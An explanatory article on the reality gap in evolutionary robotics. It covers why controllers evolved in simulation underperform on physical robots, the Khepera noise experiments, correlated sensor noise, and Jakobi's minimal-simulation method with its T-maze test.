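# The reality gap in evolutionary robotics and methods for crossing it

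## Why controllers evolved in simulation fail on real robots

Evolutionary robotics is a branch of robotics in which researchers design robots by repeated variation and selection, as in natural evolution. They usually evolve the controller, the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands, and sometimes the body as well. Since the early 1990s, they have done most of this work in computer simulation and moved only the results to a physical machine, a step they call transfer. Evolved robots often perform worse after transfer. For example, a gait that moves a simulated robot quickly across a virtual floor may leave the real one shuffling in place. The reality gap is this difference between a robot's behavior or score in simulation and on physical hardware. Three decades of work have not closed it, and a recent survey, *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), still treats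 it as an open problem for robotics as a whole.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate controllers, usually generated at random. Each candidate is stored as a genotype, a string of bits or numbers. The review article *Evolutionary robotics* describes the cycle that follows. The algorithm translates each genotype into a working controller, lets the robot (real or simulated) act in its environment for a while, and computes a fitness value from what it did. The algorithm ranks candidates by fitness, which for a walking robot might be the distance covered. This value is the only part of the cycle that represents what the designer wanted. Candidates with high fitness become parents. Their offspring inherit the parents' code with random changes, either through mutation, which alters single elements, or through crossover, which combines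 code from two parents. The offspring form the next generation, and the cycle repeats until a candidate is good enough or the algorithm has used up its budget of evaluations.

Researchers turn to simulation because evolving a controller takes so many evaluations. Glette, Klaus and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of locomotion in a simulated quadruped robot and transferral to reality*, evolved gaits for QuadraTot, a four-legged robot with 3D-printed parts and nine motorized joints. Glette (2021) gives the settings in lecture slides also titled *Evolutionary robotics*. A 314-bit genotype set the shape, phase, amplitude and centre of each joint's repeating movement. The mutation rate was 1/314, or an average of one flipped bit per offspring. With a population of 200 and 300 generations, a single run required 200 × 300 = 60,000 evaluations.

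Lee, Yosinski and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Gaits for Physical Robots with the HyperNEAT Generative Encoding*, later gave each gait 14 seconds on a robot of the same design. At that rate, 60,000 tests would take almost ten days of continuous walking, not counting the time needed to pick the robot up and return it to the start. Glette also mentions falls, constant supervision and mechanical wear. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, adds the supply of power, and cites an experiment in which a small wheeled robot needed 65 hours to evolve just collision-free driving.

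Simulation allows far more evaluations than hardware, and the extra evaluations produced faster simulated gaits. An earlier team that evolved gaits directly on QuadraTot managed 180 evaluations per run. When Lee and colleagues limited their simulated runs to 180 evaluations, the best gaits averaged 7.9 cm/s in the simulator, compared with 25.4 cm/s with 40,000 evaluations.

### Brooks's warning

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned about relying on simulation when evolutionary robotics had produced few results. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, presented in 1991 and published in 1992, he pointed out that real sensors return uncertain readings and real actuators respond uncertainly to commands. He added that researchers who work only in simulation may spend effort on problems that don't exist on real robots. Brooks thought it a "near certainty"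 that programs that worked well in simulation would fail completely on real robots. He still proposed a way of programming robots that would suit artificial evolution, but he estimated that evolved programs would have to become 10 to 100 times more complex than any yet reported to compete with hand-written ones.

The "near certainty" was too strong as a general forecast. By 1997 Jakobi could name several groups that had evolved controllers in simulation and run them successfully on real robots, and he no longer doubted that this was possible. But the behaviours were mostly simple reactions to nearby objects, and he thought it an open question whether the method would scale up.

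Brooks's points would apply equally to a program written by hand and tested only in simulation. Evolution adds further problems because it compares thousands of candidates and keeps those with the highest simulated scores. Failure can therefore have three causes: ordinary inaccuracy, which affects any simulated design; the selection of lucky errors, which comes from comparing many candidates; and structural exploits, in which a behaviour scores well only because the simulator models something wrongly.

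### Ordinary inaccuracy

According to Jakobi, a simulator models only a finite set of the real world's features, and it models those inaccurately. *Fail2Progress* (2025), a paper on learning from robot failures, lists specific differences between simulation and reality. Real perception is noisier than simulated perception and does not provide a perfect outline of every object in a cluttered scene. Simulators often model a real robot's response delays, joint limits and tendency to yield under load incompletely. Real objects differ in shape and material from their digital versions, especially when they are soft. The simulated physics of contact may also be wrong.

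Leaving one component out of a simulator can make evolved gaits much slower on the real robot, as happened with QuadraTot. Its joints run on small servo motors whose safety mechanism shuts them off under excessive current, temperature or torque, but the simulator did not model the servos. Lee and colleagues ran evolution 20 times in simulation and transferred the best gait from each run to the robot. These gaits averaged 25.4 cm/s in simulation, but the fastest on the robot reached only 14.5 cm/s. Most transferred poorly, largely because the servos were too weak and cut out. This happened even though the team had already made the robot lighter and penalized gaits that reversed the servos too often.

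Lee and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one from Glette and colleagues. Theirs did 52% better in the simulator but only 5% better on the same physical robot (14.5 against 13.8 cm/s). The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the simulated figure compares averages over 20 runs and the physical figure compares single best gaits. Still, most of the advantage disappeared on the physical robot. Lee and colleagues report a large loss of performance, but they do not report that the gaits exploited flaws in the simulator.

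The same controller can also perform differently on two copies of the same robot. The best gait from the 60,000-test work moved the QuadraTot in Oslo at 17.8 cm/s. On a second copy at Cornell University, with different foot material and a different floor, the same gait averaged 12.95 cm/s over ten trials. A simulator that reproduced either machine exactly would have mispredicted the gait's speed on the other by more than a quarter.

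The effect of a simulator's inaccuracy depends on how the controller responds to it. Jakobi expects behaviours that use feedback to correct themselves constantly to absorb small discrepancies, and he notes that most tasks tolerate some error anyway. A textbook chapter in *Physical AI* (2026) stresses the opposite tendency, in which an early mistake takes the robot into a situation that its training did not cover, its next action there is worse, and the errors compound. The same controller can show both tendencies, because feedback helps while the robot stays in situations its responses evolved to handle but can increase the error outside them.

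### Selection of lucky errors

Even if a simulator's errors were as likely to overestimate a controller's performance as to underestimate it, the winner of an evolutionary search would still do worse in reality than in simulation. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Let each candidate's simulated score be the sum of its true quality and an error:

*simulated score = true quality + error*

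Suppose a candidate's simulated score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A candidate picked before the test has an expected error of zero. If ten candidates are tested and the one with the highest simulated score is kept, the winner scores about 2.2 in simulation on average, and its true quality averages about 1.1. The search selects for lucky errors as well as for quality. Because the two vary equally here, each contributes half of the winner's score on average, and only the quality carries over to the robot.

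With 60,000 candidates, the winner scores about 6.0 in simulation and 3.0 in reality. The larger search finds a better controller but widens the gap between the two scores from 1.1 to 3.0. A more accurate simulator would reduce the share of the winning score that is due to luck. In general, the share of a high score that carries over to the real robot is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If the standard deviation of the errors were half that of quality, this share would be 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%.

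Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, derive a general form of this result. They consider a simulator whose physical parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, are uncertain. Let *J*(θ) be the expected score of a controller with settings θ over all plausible parameter values, and let *Ĵₙ*(θ) be its average score over *n* randomly drawn versions of the simulator. For any fixed θ the average is an unbiased estimate of *J*(θ). The optimizer, however, chooses θ after the draw, and picks whatever suits those particular *n* versions. It follows from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages and maxima, that

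*E*[max *Ĵₙ*(θ)] ≥ max *J*(θ),

where *E* is the average over possible draws and each maximum runs over all θ. The difference between the two sides is what Muratore and colleagues call the simulation optimization bias. The expected winning score in simulation falls, or at least does not rise, as *n* grows, so testing each controller in more versions of the simulator reduces the bias.

The derivation assumes that the real robot is one more draw from the same distribution as the simulated versions. If every version omits the same mechanism, as the QuadraTot simulator omitted the servos, averaging over more versions does not help.

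### Structural exploits

In the illustration so far, the larger search found a controller that was also better on the robot, with a true quality of 3.0 rather than 1.1, although the simulator scored it at 6.0. Real simulators also have rare, very large errors, which change this result.

*20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) describes a simulator exploit that it calls common in evolutionary robotics. Physics software holds the parts of a simulated robot together with mathematical constraints at the joints. Some movements make the calculation unstable, the constraints break, and the robot "explodes", which sends its main body off at high speed. If fitness is distance travelled, such a candidate scores very highly. The paper also mentions unrealistic jumps. A gait that gained speed because its feet slid or gripped in a way that no real floor allows would belong in the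 same class. No real robot can repeat any of these behaviours even approximately, so a controller that relies on one loses most or all of its score on transfer.

Jakobi uses the term "implementation aspects" for features of a simulator that have no counterpart in reality but that a controller can come to rely on. They arise because a simulator has to return some value in every situation, including those its builder never modelled. For example, a real sensor pointed in a certain direction might return values between 0 and 13, while the programmer has the simulated one return 7 every time. A controller that depends on the 7 will work in simulation and probably fail on the robot, though someone watching the simulation would notice nothing odd. Adding noise to simulated sensors and motors was an early remedy for this kind of dependence.

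We can add exploits to the illustration by giving one candidate in 1,000 a true quality of zero and an error of +20, leaving the others unchanged. An ordinary candidate has no realistic chance of reaching 20, so an exploit wins whenever the search includes one. A search of ten candidates includes an exploit with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰, about 1%. A search of 60,000 will include around 60 exploits, and the chance that it includes none is negligible.

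| Candidates tested | Simulated score of the best ordinary candidate | Its true quality | Chance that an exploit wins instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% |
| 60,000 | 6.0 | 3.0 | practically 100% |

The small search almost always gives the robot a mediocre controller that works, while the large search gives it one with a simulated score of 20 and a true quality of zero. Fair errors alone would leave the winner with a true quality of half its score, but the rare large error reduces it to zero. Past a certain point, more computing power makes the result worse. In this example, the winner's average true quality peaks at roughly 1.6 with about 150 candidates, and by 700 candidates it has fallen to the level of a search of ten.

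The arithmetic applies to independent draws, but evolved candidates resemble their parents. As a result, 60,000 evaluations explore less variety than 60,000 random guesses would, and a run may miss an exploit for that reason. Inheritance can also let selection gradually build an exploit that random guessing would hardly ever find. A candidate that gains a little speed by slightly straining a simulated joint becomes a parent, and some of its offspring will strain the joint more.

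Measurements on a real quadruped fit the view that selection matters as much as the simulator's average accuracy. When Mouret, Chatzilygeroudis and their collaborators transferred the best gait evolved in simulation to the robot, its fitness differed from the simulated value by more than 100%. The difference was below 10% for gaits evolved with a method that avoids badly simulated behaviours. They concluded that physics software can be surprisingly accurate for some behaviours. However, an unrestricted search is not limited to those behaviours.

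The three causes need different repairs. A model of the servos would have helped QuadraTot, and testing each candidate under more conditions reduces the effect of luck. Greater accuracy prevents an exploit only if it happens to remove the flaw being exploited, and Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis doubt that any simulator will ever be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough to make transfer easy. *Physical AI* recommends identifying the gap before changing anything. One symptom it lists is episodes that count as successes in simulation but fail in reality, which exploits would produce. To check for this, it proposes comparing the simulator's test of success with physical outcomes.

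### What counts as a successful transfer

Researchers have not agreed on what it means for a controller to cross the reality gap. Jakobi counts a controller as having crossed if the real robot does the task. A controller evolved to avoid obstacles succeeds if the robot moves around a cluttered space and avoids them, even if its movements differ from those in simulation. He concedes that this judgement is somewhat subjective, though he expects it to be uncontroversial in practice. He reports that Miglino and colleagues, in their 1995 work, compared fitness in simulation with fitness in reality and considered a transfer good if the two scores matched. Jakobi rejected this test because the comparison is not always possible. He built deliberately crude simulators whose features changed at random from trial to trial, so their fitness scores had no obvious real equivalent.

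A transfer can succeed by one criterion and fail by the other. The fastest gait of Lee and colleagues succeeds by Jakobi's standard because the robot walked, and did so faster than with any earlier gait on that machine. Yet it was over 40% slower than the simulated average of 25.4 cm/s. A controller that leaves the robot motionless both in simulation and in reality has matching scores but is useless. In the illustration without exploits, a comparison of scores favours the search of ten, with its gap of 1.1, although anyone who wants a good robot should prefer the search of 60,000. Both criteria are reasonable, but it is clearest to call a transfer successful if the robot does the task and to use "reality gap" for the remaining difference between simulated and real scores.

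Later researchers refined the comparison of scores with the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient, described in the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021). Experimenters run several controllers in simulation and on the robot, then compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. A value close to 1 predicts good transfer. The coefficient doesn't fall if the simulator overrates every controller by the same factor, which is sensible if the aim is to choose among them.

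The correlation between simulated and real performance is much less suited to catching exploits. In the illustration with fair errors only, the correlation between simulated score and true quality is 0.71. Giving one candidate in 1,000 an error of +20 lowers it only to 0.65, yet practically every search of 60,000 candidates then fails. An experimenter who tried 100 randomly chosen controllers on the robot would have a 90% chance of finding no exploits. A good average match between simulator and robot is therefore weak evidence about the one controller that a long search selects.

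*Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) proposes the criterion that the best controller in simulation should also be the best in reality. A simulator can meet this criterion even if it predicts every controller's score incorrectly. The paper points out that, for systems with random behaviour, a more accurate simulator does not necessarily yield a controller that performs better on the robot. Its method therefore adjusts the simulator to improve the robot's performance rather than to match the real dynamics.

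## Noise and measured sensor readings in the Khepera simulators

Much of the early work on the reality gap used the Khepera, a small research robot developed at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. It is a cylinder 5.8 cm wide and 3 cm high that drives on two wheels. It has eight infrared sensors, six at the front and two at the back. Each sensor emits infrared light and measures how much nearby objects reflect. The sensors can also measure ambient light. The review *Evolutionary robotics* attributes the Khepera's popularity to its size, availability and ease of programming.

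Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey concede in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995) that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate accurately than many other robots. It has no legs to slip or joints to yield, and an on-board control loop corrects its wheel speeds well enough that each wheel travels roughly the right distance over time. Researchers still had to predict its sensor readings, and they disagreed about how.

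### Equations or tables

Jakobi and colleagues wrote equations based on elementary physics and fitted the unknown constants to measurements from the robot. To calculate an infrared reading, their simulator sends ten rays from the sensor across an arc of 180 degrees and follows each one to the nearest object. The reading is

*I* = Σ cos φᵢ · (*a*/*dᵢ*² + *b*),

where the sum runs over the ten rays, *dᵢ* is the distance that ray *i* travels and φᵢ is the angle at which it leaves the sensor. Objects that are close and straight ahead therefore count most. The constants, *a* = 3515.0 and *b* = −91.4, came from experiments. The team decided by intuition and some early tests which features to model, and included the distance to an object but not its height. Ordinary light was harder. They represented a 60-watt desk lamp as five separate points of light and also calculated its reflections from the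 walls.

The alternative to modelling the physics is to record the real sensors' readings at many positions near an object and store them in a table, where the simulated robot looks up the entry for its current position. Miglino, Lund and Nolfi (1995) report that sampling the world this way, through the robot's own sensors and motors, can produce an accurate model of how a particular robot interacts with its environment. The table also captures the peculiarities of individual sensors, which the Sussex equations left out, but it covers only what researchers have measured. Jakobi and colleagues preferred equations because equations extend to new environments, although they take more computing time.

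Jakobi and colleagues also thought that an earlier table of sampled sensor readings had been too crude. Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi had used it to evolve Khepera controllers, and the behaviours transferred poorly. Jakobi and colleagues suspected that the sampled positions were too far apart, and that there were perhaps too few readings at each one to determine how much the sensors varied. They regarded their own results as support for equations, but they did not build a table for the same tasks, so their experiment shows that equations can work but not that they work better than tables. Tables could also work, since *Evolutionary robotics* reports that Miglino and colleagues used one to evolve a network that performed well on the real Khepera. The network connected sensors directly to motors, and the fitness function rewarded speed, straight movement and avoiding obstacles.

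Miglino and colleagues also found that adding a form of noise they called "conservative" to the simulation significantly reduced the gap in performance between simulation and reality. Where performance still fell after transfer, a few more generations of evolution on the real robot produced successful and robust controllers.

### A few more generations on the robot

Continued evolution on the physical robot had already restored the performance of Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi's controllers. This method can work even when nobody knows where the simulator is inaccurate, because the population already contains controllers that nearly do the task, and selection on the robot removes those that depend on the simulator's errors.

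Running a few generations on hardware is practical even when a full run is not. Jakobi and colleagues used a population of 64 and tested each controller in two trials of 20 seconds. At that rate, testing a whole population once on the robot would take about 43 minutes of driving, and a full run of 1,000 evaluations would take about 11 hours. Some groups did evolve controllers entirely on the robot. However, evolving on the robot may fit the final controller to one particular robot in one particular room.

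This combination of methods was still in use in 2017, when *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots* evolved controllers in simulation and used them as the starting point for evolution on real robots. It modelled some sensor inputs with samples from the real sensors, also used conservative noise, and cited the same 1995 work for both.

### Three levels of noise

Jakobi and colleagues' main experiment tested how much noise a simulator should have. They evolved controllers with no noise, with "observed" noise and with twice that amount. For observed noise, they added roughly normally distributed random errors to the simulated sensors and motors, with the standard deviation they had measured on the robot. They ran evolution five times at each noise level for each of two tasks, 30 runs in all.

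For obstacle avoidance, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50 cm square arena containing four cardboard cylinders. The fitness function was

*F* = *V*(1 − √*D*),

where *V* is the normalized sum of the wheel speeds over a trial. *D* is also normalized and measures how far the robot turned more to one side than to the other, since left and right turns cancel out. The formula has no penalty for collisions, because a robot in a crowded arena cannot stay fast and straight without avoiding things. For light seeking, the robot started at one end of a larger arena with a desk lamp at the other. Its fitness was higher the closer it stayed to the lamp.

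The controllers were small neural networks, typically with 10 to 12 neurons. A run took 40 minutes to an hour on a workstation. Jakobi and colleagues then loaded the evolved controllers onto the Khepera and gave each one a mark out of ten for the quality of its behaviour in simulation after repeated testing, and another for how closely its behaviour on the robot matched that in simulation.

| Task | Noise in the simulator | Mean quality in simulation | Mean correspondence | Correspondence marks for the five runs |
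|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 8, 7, 5, 7, 4 |
| Obstacle avoidance | As observed | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8, 9, 7, 9, 7 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Doubled | 4.8 | 6.8 | 8, 8, 5, 6, 7 |
| Light seeking | None | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4, 6, 8, 4, 6 |
| Light seeking | As observed | 6.8 | 7.8 | 8, 6, 9, 6, 10 |
| Light seeking | Doubled | 5.8 | 5.4 | 2, 6, 7, 6, 6 |

Observed noise gave the best average on both scores in both tasks. Averaged over the two tasks, correspondence was 5.9 without noise, 7.9 with observed noise and 6.1 with doubled noise, so doubling the noise was about as bad as leaving it out. With ten controllers at each level, observed noise led each alternative by roughly two and a half to three standard errors, a difference that would rarely happen by chance.

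The marks are weaker evidence because the researchers judged their own controllers by eye, and they do not mention hiding the noise level from the judges. They considered an objective score but did not see what form it would take. They also did not measure fitness on the robot, so readers cannot compare simulated and real scores, and they did not report how many physical trials each controller had.

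Their short descriptions of each controller follow the same pattern as the marks. Of the ten controllers evolved without noise, seven moved more noisily on the robot than in simulation. Nine of the ten evolved with doubled noise became less noisy or less responsive on the robot. Of the ten evolved with observed noise, four behaved almost exactly as in simulation and six were a little noisier, which may mean that the real robot was still slightly more variable than the simulated one.

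The noise level also affected how good the controllers were before transfer. Without noise, evolution tended to produce "hit or miss" controllers, which did extremely well from some starting positions and extremely badly from others. With only two trials per evaluation, such a controller could score well if both starting positions happened to suit it. Doubled noise also made scores depend on luck, because the same controller could receive very different scores in two otherwise identical evaluations. Jakobi and colleagues thought it was probably a coincidence that the noise level that gave the best behaviour in simulation also gave the best match with reality.

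### Controllers that relied on the wrong noise

Two of the 30 controllers show how a wrong noise level can create a simulator exploit. One evolved to avoid obstacles in simulation without noise. It always turned through exactly 90 degrees, so it circled the simulated arena indefinitely and earned a high score. It could ignore everything on one side because its path never brought an obstacle there. The real Khepera never responds in exactly the same way twice, so its turns were slightly more or less than 90 degrees. The robot drifted off the circuit and ran into objects on the side it ignored.

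The other light-seeking controller evolved with doubled noise was close to optimal in simulation, if somewhat jittery. On the robot, Jakobi and colleagues found it "totally useless". It jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed away into the rear wall. It scored 2 out of 10 for correspondence, the lowest mark in the experiment.

This controller used one light sensor on each side, each driving the opposite wheel. The sensors were placed so that both were only just lit when the robot faced the lamp directly. The network divided its inputs into bands, and this faint light fell into the lowest band, which did not drive the wheels forward. At the real noise level, the two readings never reached the next band together, so the robot turned one way and then the other without advancing. With doubled noise, both readings occasionally reached the next band together, and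 the simulated robot moved forward.

An example with invented numbers shows why doubling the noise can have such a large effect. Suppose the two sensors have independent, normally distributed errors, and a reading must rise by two standard deviations at the observed noise level to reach the next band. One sensor then reaches the band in 2.3% of time steps, and both reach it together in 0.05%. The simulator updates ten times a second, so a 20-second trial has 200 steps, and the robot gets a forward push about once in ten trials. With doubled noise, the same rise is only one standard deviation, so both sensors reach the band together in 2.5% of steps. The robot then gets about five pushes per trial, almost 50 times as many as before.

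Researchers added noise to prevent such dependence, but this controller depended on the noise itself. The searches found both exploits in runs of only 1,000 evaluations each, a sixtieth of the number in the QuadraTot work.

### Sensor errors that rise and fall together

Simulators usually gave each sensor its own independent random error, which can be wrong even when the noise is the right size. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, tested whether the errors of real sensors are independent. She placed two light sensors an inch apart, ran them from separate circuit boards and batteries so that a shared power supply could not affect both, and recorded their readings every second for a minute.

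The two sensors' errors were often strongly correlated. The correlation was 85% with a 75-watt bulb two feet away, but only 5% with the bulb one foot away. In ordinary room light, it was 76% with the overhead lights on and 98% with them off. Neighbouring pixels in a video image were less correlated, at 14% to 37%.

Correlation between the two sensors' errors could have mattered as much as the amount of noise in the light-seeking example above. If both sensors always had the same error, they would both reach the next band in 2.3% of steps at the observed noise level. This would produce between four and five pushes per trial, nearly as many as the doubled, independent noise did.

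Meeden's remedy was to split the noise into two parts:

*reading = expected value + shared error + individual error*

The simulator draws the shared error once for each group of neighbouring sensors and the individual error separately for each sensor. If the shared error ranges up to *d* percent of the reading and the individual error up to *i* percent, the correlation between two sensors with equal expected values is *d*²/(*d*² + *i*²). Shared error of 8% and individual error of 2% give a correlation of 94%, while the reverse gives 6%.

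She tested the model on a Khepera that stayed in one place and had to keep turning to face a light while random disturbances changed its heading. At 5% total noise, she compared independent errors with a mixture of 3% shared and 2% individual noise. At 10%, she made the same comparison with a mixture of 5% each. For each of the four conditions, she evolved controllers ten times in simulation, tested the best one on the robot, continued evolution on the robot and tested again.

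Immediately after transfer, fitness fell sharply with both models. It fell further with independent noise, but the difference was not statistically significant. The mixed noise had a significant advantage only after further evolution on the robot, and only at the 5% noise level, where average fitness was 0.795 against 0.763. At 10% noise the two models performed similarly, at 0.770 and 0.757. Meeden concluded that the mixed-noise model significantly improved transfer. Her results support this for controllers that evolve further on the robot, but not for zero-shot transfer, in which the controller runs on the robot without further adjustment. She reports that performance fell, but does not report that controllers exploited flaws in the simulator.

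The mixed noise was weaker as well as correlated, which complicates the comparison. Two independent errors partly cancel out, so a mixture of 3% and 2% has a standard deviation about 28% smaller than a single error of 5%. The lower noise level probably explains little of the mixed noise's advantage of 0.032, because halving the independent noise from 10% to 5% raised the final fitness by only 0.006.

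### When too much noise is safer than too little

Before any of these experiments, Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz (1990) of the US Naval Research Laboratory had advised erring on the side of more noise. In *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition*, they evolved sets of if-then rules for a simulated plane that had to evade a missile. They evolved some sets with perfect sensors and others with sensors whose errors had a standard deviation of 10% of their range, or 36 degrees for the missile's heading. They then tested each set with both kinds of sensors.

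Rules evolved with perfect sensors did poorly when the sensors were noisy, but rules evolved with noise did not do significantly worse without it. Grefenstette and colleagues concluded that the training conditions should match the real ones as closely as possible, but that if they cannot match, too much noise is better than too little, because evolution can exploit false regularities in noise-free sensor readings. The controller that always turned through 90 degrees, evolved five years later, is a good example.

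The advice became common. Meeden repeats it, citing both Jakobi and colleagues and the naval group, although the doubled-noise light seeker is a counterexample. In *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics*, Sofge, Potter and colleagues (2007) contrast the two results and accept that unreasonably high noise can also do harm. Schultz, one of the 1990 authors, was a co-author.

The naval experiment was a narrower test than the advice suggests. Its "target environment" was another version of the same simulator, not a physical plane or robot, and the two versions differed only in sensor noise in this test. The experiment shows that excess noise does not necessarily harm a controller, but not that noise protects it against mistakes in the simulated physics. Jakobi and colleagues did test on a real robot, but they considered their evidence that noise can blur such mistakes inconclusive.

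Grefenstette and colleagues also used a different measure from Jakobi and colleagues. They counted how often the plane escaped, while Jakobi and colleagues scored how closely real behaviour matched simulated behaviour. On that score, a controller that moves more calmly on the robot than in simulation loses marks even if it does the task well. Most controllers evolved with doubled noise differed from their simulated behaviour in roughly this way, so their average mark of 6.1 probably understates how useful they were. Too much noise might have scored better than too little if Jakobi and colleagues had counted successful robots instead.

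The advice holds when noise only makes information less reliable. A controller that can do the task with poor readings can usually do it with better ones, as the naval group's rules did. The advice fails when the controller depends on noise to do the task, as the light seeker did, since its forward movement came from random errors. This dependence is most likely when a controller has thresholds that a random error can push a reading across. Researchers can check for it before transfer by rerunning the winning controller in the simulator with less noise. The light seeker would have failed this test if Jakobi and colleagues explained its behavior correctly.

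Extra noise makes good behaviour harder to find, even when no controller exploits it. When Jakobi and colleagues doubled the noise, the quality of behaviour in simulation fell in both tasks. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found a related effect in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They added measured amounts of noise to the way simulated environments respond to an agent's actions. Agents trained with less noise sometimes did better in a noisy environment than agents trained in that same environment. This means that matching the training noise exactly to the real noise is not always the best choice. It does not show that a controller trained without noise would work on a robot, because all the environments were simulated.

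## Minimal simulations that vary everything the robot should not rely on

The light seeker that failed on the Khepera relied on noise that the simulator supplied in every trial. Generalizing from this failure, Jakobi argued in his 1997 paper that the amount of noise matters less than which features of a simulator stay the same from trial to trial, because a controller can come to depend on those features. He proposed building simulators in which the only dependable features are ones that the real world shares, and called this the "radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis".

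Matarić and Cliff argued in 1996 that if transfer requires a carefully validated simulator, more complicated robots will need more complicated simulators. Eventually these would run too slowly, or take too long to build, to be worth having. Jakobi replied that a simulator has to be accurate only about the things a controller uses.

### Two conditions for transfer

The designer first chooses a base set, the interactions between robot and environment that the controller may rely on. It might include how infrared sensors respond to a nearby wall, or how the wheels respond to motor commands. The simulator models these interactions. Anything else that a controller could come to depend on is an implementation aspect.

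According to Jakobi, a controller will transfer if it meets two conditions. It must rely on the base set alone, which he calls being "base set exclusive". It must also be "base set robust", meaning that it still does the task despite the errors in the simulator's model of the base set. This part of the argument is true almost by definition, since a controller that meets both conditions has nothing left to fail on. The open question is whether a simulator can make evolution produce such controllers. Jakobi's recipe for doing so has three steps:

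1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the behaviour, and build a simulator that includes a model of it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect randomly from trial to trial, so widely that a controller cannot score well reliably unless it ignores them all.
3. Vary the base set aspects from trial to trial as well, enough to cover the likely errors in the model but not so much that no reliable controller evolves.

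Step 2 varies a feature to make it useless to the controller, while the variation in step 3 leaves a feature useful but imprecise. For step 3, Jakobi suggests setting the ranges by how inaccurate the designer believes the model to be. Step 2 has no comparable rule, but ideally the different versions of an implementation aspect would share nothing that a controller could use.

Designers can also add implementation aspects to save work. If sensor readings are easy to model in some places and hard in others, they can model the easy places and use random readings for the hard ones. To score reliably, a controller must then use a strategy that doesn't depend on the readings from the hard places. Jakobi uses the term "minimal simulation" for a simulator that models only what the task needs.

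### Why the variation comes between trials

A controller can use noise that is always present, as the light seeker did, so adding heavy noise to every implementation aspect is not enough.

Suppose a simulator cannot model sensor readings near a junction, so its designer fills in new random values at every time step. A controller could use this jitter as a signal to turn. It would turn in the right place every time in simulation but miss the junction on the robot, where the readings would be fairly steady. If the designer instead makes the readings jitter in one third of trials, stay at their maximum in another third and stay low in the rest, the same controller gets its signal in only a third of trials. It therefore scores lower on average than a controller that turns when it detects the wall ahead.

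Such a controller could still score well by luck. If each evaluation has ten trials, it would get jitter in all ten about once in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 evaluations. In a run of 300,000 evaluations, the number in Jakobi's first experiment, this could happen about five times at most. But his algorithm retested both parents whenever they produced offspring, so a lucky score would seldom last long.

Real sensors and motors are noisy, so a simulator also needs noise within each trial. Jakobi treats this noise as part of the base set and recommends changing its level between trials, but in the first experiment he kept the sensor noise at one level, roughly that of the real sensors.

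### A T-maze made of two corridors

In the first experiment, a Khepera drove down a corridor and passed a light on its left or right. At the T-junction at the end, it had to turn towards the side where the light had been. By then the light was behind it, so the controller needed some form of memory.

Jakobi simulated the T-maze using only straight corridors. The Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so from almost every position in the maze their readings are the same as in an endless straight corridor. When the simulated robot had travelled a set distance, the program took it out of the first corridor, turned it 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of a second one, facing the wall. The base set consisted of the robot's movement, the infrared readings from straight corridor walls, and the difference between bright and ordinary light. The program had about 300 lines of code and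 two look-up tables, with 72 and 80 values.

The two simulated corridors differ from a real T-maze at the junction. A real robot facing the far wall has the opening of the first corridor behind it, while the simulated robot had a continuous wall there. Jakobi treated this stretch of wall, up to about 5 cm on either side of the opening's position, as an implementation aspect. The simulation gave maximum sensor readings for it in some trials and low or completely random ones in others.

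| Feature varied between trials | Range | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the light | Left or right | Controller must not rely on it |
| Width of both corridors | 13 to 23 cm | Controller must not rely on it |
| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm | Controller must not rely on it |
| Length of the lit section | 2 to 12 cm | Controller must not rely on it |
| Starting direction | Up to 22.5 degrees off straight ahead | Controller must not rely on it |
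| Readings from the wall behind the robot at the junction | Maximum, low or random | Controller must not rely on them |
| Modelled distance at which an infrared reading reaches its maximum | 4.1 to 6.1 cm | Controller must tolerate errors |
| Modelled distance at which an infrared reading falls to zero | 7.1 to 10.1 cm | Controller must tolerate errors |
| Wheel speeds | A random offset, fixed for the trial | Controller must tolerate errors |

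The controllers were networks of ten neurons. A controller's fitness was its average score over ten 15-second trials. In each trial, the robot earned points for distance covered and a bonus of 100 for turning the right way. A controller that ignored the light would earn the bonus in only about half the trials.

Networks with almost perfect scores evolved consistently within about 1,000 generations. Each generation had 100 breeding events, and each event required three evaluations, one for the offspring and one for each parent. The total simulated time was therefore 1,000 generations × 300 evaluations × 10 trials × 15 seconds = 45 million seconds, or just over 17 months. Jakobi's paper gives the same total but writes the product as 300 × 15 × 10 × 100, where the last factor should be 1,000.

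The computer took about four hours, so the simulation ran roughly 3,100 times faster than the real robot. The more detailed Khepera simulator of 1995 ran only 11 to 17 times faster than real time, although a faster computer may explain part of the difference.

Jakobi then tested one typical network on the real Khepera, 20 times in each of three corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide, with the light on the left in half the trials and on the right in the other half. The robot completed the task in all 60 trials, usually by a nearly optimal path. The 11 cm corridor was narrower than any in the simulator and left the robot less than 3 cm on each side, so the controller also worked slightly outside the range in which it had evolved.

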